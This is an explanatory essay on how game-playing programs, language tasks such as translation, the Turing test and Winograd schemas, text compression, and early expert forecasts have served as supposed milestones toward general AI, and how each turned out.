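A policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained one to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million examples from an online Go server. Without any search, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that used Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind then had the network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. This reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, raised the network's win rate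 against Pachi to 85%.

A value network supplied the missing evaluation function. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner of each from a single position, so nobody had to write rules for what makes a group of stones alive.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network that had learned from human play selected which moves to consider, so the program could ignore most of the 200 or so available. The value network scored the resulting positions, and a faster, cruder policy played some of them out to the end of the game to give a second estimate.

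In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Commentators best remembered its 37th move in the second game, which almost all of them thought no human would play. The policy network trained on human games had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until the move convinced him it was creative. Kasparov had reacted to Deep Blue in much the same way. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo had gone beyond imitating people at Go, but it isn't evidence of any ability outside Go. A DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", and Dean broadly agrees, because it combined standard methods on a very large scale.

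### AlphaZero's three games

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games. It beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019). Later in 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked.

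A single network takes a position and returns two things: p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they take account of what the search found further ahead. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

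l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gives v = 0.2 to a player who goes on to win (z = 1), the penalty is 0.64, but a forecast of 0.9 would have reduced it to 0.01. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those found by the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next searches, which provide better moves to learn from, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

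After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 | 34 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this selective search arguably more "human-like". Herbert Simon had counted on selective search, and it did produce a chess program stronger than any before it, but twenty years after a brute-force program had beaten the world champion.

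### A general method and a general system

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games, and the copy trained on chess could not play Go.

When people call work on game-playing AI general, they may mean the trained system, the training method or the lesson for researchers. A method is general if engineers can use it to build systems for different tasks, and a lesson is general if it helps researchers with problems that neither the system nor the method was designed for. AGI requires a general-purpose system, but a general method may produce only a series of special-purpose ones.

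AlphaZero's method was far more general than anything in Deep Blue. Dean traces its later uses, including MuZero (2020), which learned Atari video games without being given their rules. The same approach later improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%. DeepMind also made specialised versions for designing chips, multiplying matrices, sorting data and proving olympiad mathematics problems. Despite their names, the protein program AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve don't appear to descend from AlphaGo.

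Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that success at games is not an early warning of human-level AI. In an article that a critic reprints in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, he says the "bulk of so-called artificial intelligence in these games" is human effort to frame the problem and design the solution. He thought this explained why it takes years to carry a success from one narrow task to the next, and noted that AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

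The details of AlphaZero mostly support him. People gave it the rules, a way of representing the board and the moves, and a definition of winning. Lyre regarded AlphaZero and its relatives as remarkable steps towards AGI, but thought their need for someone to specify a target showed how far off AGI still was. The later applications needed the same kind of help. To look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, DeepMind first had to turn the search into a game with moves and a score. Partly to avoid such help, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses game-like puzzles whose rules the machine has to find out for itself.

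Etzioni overstates his case when he says AlphaGo "merely ran the algorithm the people had created". Its builders could not have written down what the value network learned, and that inability had held up Go programs for decades. The critic who reprinted his article agrees that games are far from conclusive evidence that AGI is near, but replies that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, needed little human framing. Its builders "just gave it pretty much the whole Internet". That example concerns machine learning in general and does not rebut Etzioni's point about games.

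### Watson, StarCraft II and Dota 2

IBM's Watson looked more like a general system than any chess or Go program. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The clues were in ordinary language and could be about almost anything, but they all called for short factual answers. IBM had built Watson to find candidate answers in a large store of text and score them. IBM then tried to sell the technology to hospitals, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health data business. Today's language models, which can answer many kinds of questions, came from a different line of research.

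The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 are harder than Go in some respects, because players act in real time and can't see everything their opponents do. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, ranking above 99.8% of active players. Like AlphaGo, it began by imitating human games. It played only StarCraft, and any influence it had outside the game is hard to trace.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters. The trained system could only play Dota 2, but its training method had other uses. OpenAI used the same algorithm, PPO, and the same code to teach a robot hand to turn a block, and in 2022 it used PPO to train language models to follow instructions. PPO was older than OpenAI Five, so the game's contribution was evidence that the algorithm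 worked on a very large scale.

### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

The best case for Go as a partial precursor of AGI comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the AlphaGo breakthrough still informs the company's work towards AGI. ITPro's *'A definitive preview of the AI era'* reports that Google's Gemini language models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and its successor. Neither statement is specific enough to show how much Gemini draws on the Go work, and both favour the company's account of its own history.

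The role of reinforcement learning is better documented. OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had trained its first reasoning model, o1, by large-scale reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model called R1. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek left out the usual stage of imitating worked examples, much as AlphaGo Zero had left out human games. As in Go, the model can learn from its own attempts because there is a definite test of success.

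The evidence that search carried over is much weaker. DeepSeek reported that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and could not make it work on a large scale. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game can, and the company found it hard to train a value network that could judge an unfinished solution. The same two difficulties had kept Deep Blue's method from working at Go. R1 writes out a single line of reasoning, in which it may go back and correct itself, and does not build a tree of scored positions. People sometimes compare a reasoning model's long working to AlphaGo's search, but for R1 this is only an analogy, based on the fact that both spend more computing on a harder decision.

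Reinforcement learning is also decades older than AlphaGo, so its use in reasoning models does not by itself show that the idea came from Go. AlphaGo was a famous demonstration that reinforcement learning could take a system past the people it had first imitated. AlphaZero started from random play, and after millions of games it had learned only one game. Reasoning models are broader because of the text they learn from first. DeepSeek started from a language model that had already learned from a huge body of text and could discuss law or cooking before it received any reward for solving a problem.

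## Language tasks thought to require the whole of intelligence

Long before large language models, many researchers expected ordinary language to be a better test of general intelligence than any game. A chess program can ignore everything outside the board, but people talk and write about everything, so a machine that handled their language well would seem to need most of their knowledge. Researchers called tasks of this kind "AI-complete". They held this view of translation, conversation and even working out what a pronoun refers to, though they did not always use the term.

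### What "AI-complete" means

An AI-complete task is as hard as building AGI, so a machine that can do it could, with little further work, do everything else that takes intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term. It was in print by 1987, when Erik Mueller wrote in his doctoral dissertation that daydreaming was "one more AI-complete problem" and that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others.

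Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is whether a van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but anyone who has one can add up the distances. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be turned into it by a quick procedure, called a reduction. A reduction from timetabling to van routes would turn any set of classes, rooms and teachers into a map that had a short enough route exactly when the classes had a workable timetable. A fast method for routes would therefore also give a fast method for timetables. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, theorists found that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems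 in physics, biology, industry and logic were equivalent in this sense.

Nobody has shown anything similar for AI-complete tasks. Roman Yampolskiy proposed a definition in 2012 that follows the original closely: people can solve the problem, and a quick procedure converts every other AI problem into it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives the usual argument that the Turing test qualifies because the judge can pose any other problem as a question. This reduction is easy because a conversation can be about anything, so a machine that could converse about everything as well as people do could also translate a letter when asked. To show that translation is AI-complete, somebody would have to do the reverse and turn every possible conversation into sentences whose translations supply the replies. No such proof appears to exist for any of the tasks below.

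It would be hard to prove that a language task is AI-complete. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) notes that proving a reduction to a problem about human behaviour requires a rigorous mathematical definition of that behaviour, although it might be possible to check a reduction empirically. Complexity theorists also require a reduction to be weaker than the problems it connects, because a powerful enough reduction could solve the problem by itself, making the label meaningless. Informal discussions of AI-completeness have no such rule, so translation could be called AI-complete even if engineers needed another twenty years to turn a perfect translation program into a general intelligence, and the hard part lay in that later work.

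Calling a task "AI-complete" means conjecturing that only an AGI could do it, so a single special-purpose program that did the task could refute the claim.

### Translation and the box in the pen

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated Russian into English. The system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration made the front pages and led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future, as Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

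The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose between two words. Readers immediately understand that it means the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

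Bar-Hillel was disputing an idea, popular since a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver, that a machine could work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side. He argued that this works only for intelligent readers. A machine might follow the rule that "pen" means the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It would then get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because there "pen" means a playpen. Readers understand both sentences because they know roughly how big pens, playpens and inkstands are.

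Colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people can also infer endless facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

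Bar-Hillel also warned against extrapolating from partial success in machine translation. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy". A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and seem to have done most of the work, but he thought the remaining 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%. He recommended that machines translate with the help of a human editor.

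For about thirty years Bar-Hillel seemed to be right. According to Asia Times, the ALPAC report, a critical official review, led to drastic cuts in research funding in the 1960s, and work based on hand-written rules advanced linguistics but produced no viable translation system. Nirenburg (1995) still recommended Bar-Hillel's writings to researchers, and summarised his central thesis as the claim that high-quality translation requires a machine to process meaning.

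Programs later improved by a route he had not considered. Matt Mahoney, a researcher in data compression, describes the statistical method in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. To translate a sentence x, the program looks for the sentence s in the other language that maximises

P(x | s) × P(s)

The first factor measures how well s accounts for the original, and the second measures how likely anyone is to write s. Suppose a program is translating Bar-Hillel's sentence into French. "Dans le parc" (in the playpen) and "dans le stylo" (in the writing pen) match the English about equally well, so the choice depends on the second factor. French writers describe toy boxes in playpens more often than in writing pens, so a good model of French assigns the playpen version a higher probability, even though it has not been given the sizes of the objects.

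This does not settle Bar-Hillel's argument, because a correct translation is compatible with two explanations. The program may have absorbed a rough universal encyclopedia from text, in which case he was right about what translation needs and wrong only in thinking that no machine could have it. Or it may translate well without that knowledge, in which case he was wrong about the need. His own sentence is no longer much use as a test, because it has appeared in decades of writing about translation, the sort of text that language models learn from.

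It's also hard to say when a machine met the milestone. Programs that could only translate were useful to millions of people before large language models existed, so useful translation was not AI-complete. But Bar-Hillel's standard was to match a qualified human translator on every kind of text, without an editor's help. Language models now translate as one skill among many, and no one knows whether a program built only for translation could have reached his standard.

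### Conversation and the Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine could be called intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing chose this format because questions and answers can cover almost any area of human activity.

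The contests that followed were mostly poor. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dismisses the best known, the Loebner competition, as being of "dubious worth", and calls Eugene Goostman, a chatbot hailed as passing the test, "clearly non-intelligent". Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, later ran more careful trials. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports the first, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions. Real people did so in 66%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. Each interrogator talked to only one partner at a time, which makes the test easier for the machine because there is no real person to compare it with.

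In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen used Turing's three-party format. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, then had to decide which was the human. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

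The researchers gave some models only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They gave others a persona as well. In the version for Prolific participants, the persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

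| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. Jones and Bergen call the result the first robust evidence that any system passes the original three-party test.

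The persona makes the result harder to interpret. It raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing what the model knew or how well it could reason, so the difference must come from its manner. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave this way by default, and that being easy to redirect is part of what makes these models flexible. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That seems only partly right, because a trick can beat a real person if interrogators judge by the quality it imitates. The most common kind of reason interrogators gave, at 27%, was linguistic style.

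Interrogators also rarely used the freedom Turing's format gave them. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who said something bizarre, or tried to override the machine's instructions, were the most accurate. One of the best reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. This weakens the argument that, because an interrogator can pose any problem, the Turing test is AI-complete. The model had been instructed to play a persona that neither had wide knowledge nor pretended to, so if asked to prove a theorem, it might well have said it couldn't, as most people would.

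Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence at best indirectly. The first system to pass was at least general-purpose, unlike Deep Blue or AlphaGo. But passing was not an early sign of broad ability. GPT-4o could already write programs, translate and answer questions on most subjects, yet with plain instructions it did only about as well as ELIZA on the test.

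### Pronoun puzzles

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2010. He wanted one that was easy to mark and hard to fool, and he found a model in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema. The best known is his own:

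The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large].

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Readers can tell because they know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. A program that picks the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times and be right only once. Any program that ignores the changed word will likewise give the same answer twice. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such programs should average 50%, while people score about 95%.

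The rules also exclude pairs whose wording reveals the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence in which a racecar overtakes a school bus because it was going so "fast" also fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), the original idea was that solving the puzzles would in principle require a deep understanding of the text and the situation it describes. The designers also believed that if a machine solved the challenge, researchers would be able to build agents capable of tasks that people had considered unique to human intelligence.

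Several colleagues doubted the challenge at the time. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's designers, that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy thought it was the kind of problem a smart graduate student could solve.

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, which the organisers had collected for a preliminary round because true Winograd schemas are hard to write. The best system scored 58%, and the others did no better than chance.

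Three years later, language models had nearly solved the puzzles. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan was then a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. By November another team had reached 90.1%. A language model can attempt a schema by replacing the pronoun with each noun and comparing the probabilities of the resulting sentences. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large" should be more probable than the same sentence ending "because the suitcase is too large". The most successful teams also trained their models further on similar puzzles.

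### How a machine can pass early

Kocijan and several of the challenge's designers concluded in their 2022 post-mortem that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed, as many people had about chess, that a machine would have to do the task the way people do. They also discussed more specific weaknesses, which can affect any narrow test of a broad ability.

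Some of the sentences contained statistical clues their writers had missed. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought another, and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. A search engine found 481,000 pages with the phrase "moving out of his old house" and two with "moving out of his new house", so a program could choose the old house by comparing page counts. Other researchers identified 37 such sentences among the 273. But a program that relied on these clues alone, getting all 37 right and guessing the rest, would score only about 57%.

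Models may also have memorised some of the answers, since the schemas had been on the web for years and language models learn from web text. The trophy sentence alone appears in hundreds of articles. But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation either, because in June 2019 a model scored 89% on a version of the test whose questions came from an unpublished collection.

The fixed format probably mattered more. Every question offers two answers and requires no explanation, so a developer can collect thousands of similar questions and train a model on them. The team that reached 90.1% had assembled about 44,000. A model trained this way may use what it has learned about sizes only to choose between two nouns, not to plan how to pack a case. Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to correct for such problems, and found that existing models performed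 significantly worse. Other researchers found that models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice.

Several researchers suggested in 2013 that the challenge should require explanations, but the designers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Kocijan and colleagues think that tests that are easy to mark generally tend to be less conclusive. The Turing test lets the interrogator ask anything, but in practice it was narrow too, because the five minutes went to small talk.

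A defender of the schemas can reply that later language models resolve such pronouns without special training, and do much else besides. The post-mortem accepts that language models able to solve the existing schemas would probably also solve new ones on other subjects. It also notes that Elazar's criticism applied to models with special training, not to the more recent successes of models without it. It suggests better tests of common sense, such as reading a long document and answering free-form questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, although they still make mistakes.

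On this view, the schemas failed as a proof but were a reasonable warning sign. Broad abilities did follow within a few years, in systems built by the same method of training large networks to predict text. Nothing comparable followed from Deep Blue. The original argument still fails, because the models of 2019 solved the puzzles while lacking most of the common sense that the puzzles were supposed to require. Later success at pronouns also does not show that a model's common sense is reliable elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues observed in 2022 that AI systems were more likely to go wrong about a pot falling off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious. This is a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines.

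### Text prediction as a source of many skills

Kocijan and colleagues explain the difference between pronouns and chess by noting that most people play chess badly and are no less intelligent for it, while nearly everyone resolves pronouns. But what the winning systems had learned is a better explanation of what happened afterwards. Knowing that wood floats or that people resent ingratitude doesn't help a chess engine choose a move. In ordinary text, almost any fact or skill helps to predict some sentence. The next word may depend on grammar, a date, the result of a sum or what an angry customer is likely to say. Training that rewards better prediction therefore rewards all these abilities a little, without anyone having to list them.

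The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* gives an example of a technical article with twelve words missing. A reader can guess some from nearby words alone, but others require grammar. One gap comes just before a list of two items, so filling it with "two" requires counting them. A few others require knowledge of the subject.

Before large language models existed, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed testing AI by how well it compresses text. A program that predicts text well can also compress it. If a model gives the actual next word a probability p, a compressor can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. For example, if the text is "Roses are red", a model that gives "red" a probability of 1/2 after "Roses are" needs one bit for the word, while a model that gives it 1/1,024 needs ten. Better predictions over a whole text therefore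 produce a smaller file. The same knowledge about roses that helps a program answer "What are roses?" also helps it complete "Roses are ___".

His argument that compression amounts to AI is short. Suppose a machine knows P(s), the probability that a person would produce any string of text s. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can then compute

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine chooses its answers with these probabilities, they will have the same distribution as a person's, and no interrogator could tell the two apart. Mahoney thought perfect compression even harder than passing the Turing test, because a machine can pass with an imperfect model by favouring the likeliest answers. In the 2006 version of his *Rationale* he called text compression "AI-hard".

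In the same year, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter began offering a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* describes such compression "as a path to AGI". The extract has since grown to one gigabyte. An entry's size includes the decompression program, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside it.

The forecast that text prediction would produce broad ability has held up very well. Mahoney considered it an open question whether a machine could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, and machines have since done so. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the same relation holds for programming, since code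 follows much stricter rules than ordinary language.

Mahoney's more detailed predictions were less accurate. *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, an early web page on his research, estimated that 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text would be enough to solve the problem. The large models that Kocijan and colleagues discuss learned from about half a trillion words, which is roughly 300 times the upper estimate when counted in characters. Mahoney had also argued against using much more than a gigabyte, partly because he thought it would lead to worse models for language applications, but developers later got much better models from much more text.

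The prize has had little to do with that progress. Because the program's size counts toward the score, a large trained network can't compete. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. The contest file is only one gigabyte. The essay calls the prize's theory impeccable but finds almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years.

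In September 2024 the winning program reduced the file to 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per original byte. Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter, that the limit for ordinary English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The two figures can't safely be compared, because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of easily compressed markup, and Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people could predict the file. The prize's organisers expected most people to accept better-than-human compression as AGI. If the record is already better than a person could do, that expectation was wrong, since the winning program only compresses text.

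Mahoney's argument applies only to a perfect model, so it gives no compression score at which general intelligence should appear. The score is also an average over a gigabyte of text, and most of the compression comes from spelling, grammar and common phrases. The one step in a proof that takes insight may account for only a few bits, so two models could have nearly the same score even though only one of them can find that step.

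## Early lists and the order in which tasks were expected to fall

The forecasts about chess, Go and pronoun puzzles each concerned a single task. A list of several tasks may also imply the order in which machines will master them, so it can be wrong in three ways. It can get the dates wrong or the order wrong, and the order can be right even if every date is off by decades. It can also be wrong about what success would show, for example by assuming that a machine that became chess champion would be good at other things.

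### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as their joint work. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
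- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the last prediction in full. The version in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) stops at "qualitative statements". The shortened prediction could hardly have failed, since many psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

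| Prediction | Did it happen? | Kind of system | Did unlike abilities follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Yes, in 1997 | Special-purpose (Deep Blue) | No |
| New theorem | Arguably, in 1996 | Special-purpose (EQP) | No |
| Valued music | Arguably, by the 1990s | Special-purpose (EMI) | No |
| Psychology as programs | No | Not a task for a machine | – |

EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. Because a person had posed the problem, a strict judge might say that EQP proved a theorem without discovering one, and date the milestone to the recent mathematical results of language models instead. EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, recombined features of a composer's works into new pieces in the same style. Some listeners mistook its Bach imitations for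 real Bach, but critics disagreed about their value.

On a generous reading, three of the four predictions had come true by 1997, about forty years after the talk rather than the ten Simon predicted. He also told his audience that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched the range of the human mind. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, and notes that Simon gave no date for it. If Simon saw his milestones as steps towards a machine with that range, choosing them was a more serious error than getting the timing wrong, because Deep Blue couldn't prove theorems and EQP couldn't play chess.

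The mathematician Richard Bellman objected the following year. In *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman was right about the ten years, but an onlooker would have struggled to know whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues studied the similar optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. They judged that, by all reasonable measures, the conference's predictions should have been much more reliable than those of Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, but Dreyfus's predictions turned out better.

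### Products expected by the 1980s

Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a 1972 poll of computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. A majority expected it within fifty years, or by about 2022. On most people's view of AGI, that was too early. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself.

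The list of tasks comes from a study separate from that poll, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues. They described products that might result from progress in AI and asked experts when prototypes would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. In IEEE Spectrum (1974), Firschein and colleagues reported that 41 experts took part. They acknowledged that some participants disagreed with the approach but answered half-heartedly because revising the questionnaire seemed too much trouble.

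Firschein and colleagues gave expected dates for nine products. They thought machines were still far from human-like intelligence and did not offer the products as signs of AGI, but their list can be used to check the predicted dates and order, and to see which tasks turned out to need a general-purpose system. The outcomes below are approximate because most of the products arrived gradually, in partial versions.

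| Product | Prototype expected | Did it happen? | Kind of system | Did unlike abilities follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by face, voice or fingerprint | Late 1970s | Fingerprints in the 1980s, faces in the 2010s | Special-purpose | No |
| Factory robot that coordinates eye and hand | About 1980 | Roughly on time, for simple parts | Special-purpose | No |
| Order-taker that understands speech | About 1980 | By about 2000, for limited subjects | Special-purpose | No |
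| Medical diagnostician | About 1980 | Single diseases first, a wide range in the 2020s | Special-purpose, then general-purpose | The general-purpose systems already had them |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | Not clearly | – | – |
| Tutor close to a human teacher's level | Early 1980s | Arguably, in the 2020s | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| System that gathers facts and draws inferences | Early 1980s | Arguably, in the 2020s | General-purpose | The system already had them |
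| Typewriter that takes dictation as well as a typist | Mid-1980s | In the 2010s | Special-purpose | Partly, through shared methods |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Only in part | Special-purpose | No |

Most of the dates were decades too early. The date for the factory robot was the most accurate, probably because such a robot nearly existed already. A Hitachi machine could pick objects off a moving conveyor using a television camera, and General Motors had demonstrated a system that aligned a car wheel with its studs. The article warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later.

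The experts expected all nine products to arrive within about ten years of each other, so their forecasts implied little about the order. They expected the tutor before the dictation machine, but the dictation machine came first. Special-purpose systems were enough for products with narrow outputs, such as a name or a transcript. The tutor and the fact-gathering system have to handle whatever a student asks or a document contains, and they did not arrive until language models did. This pattern would be useful for judging newer lists, but it rests on nine products scored with hindsight.

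The experts had in mind a game player that could be taught a new game as one would teach a human opponent, and that could play at any level from novice to master. AlphaZero reached master level at three games in 2017, which might have satisfied someone who read only the product's name and not its description, but it needed a separately trained copy for each game. A language model can accept new rules in plain words, but that doesn't mean it can play the game at master level.

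*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a blog post by the law firm Aird & Berlis, judges the whole list similarly. It says the study's products also included self-driving cars, household robots and computer psychiatry, and that "all this exists right now to one extent or another", a standard almost any list would meet.

### Two famous quotations

Much of the early forecasters' bad reputation rests on two quotations, and Muehlhauser went back to the sources of both. The first comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was "made up".

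There are good reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

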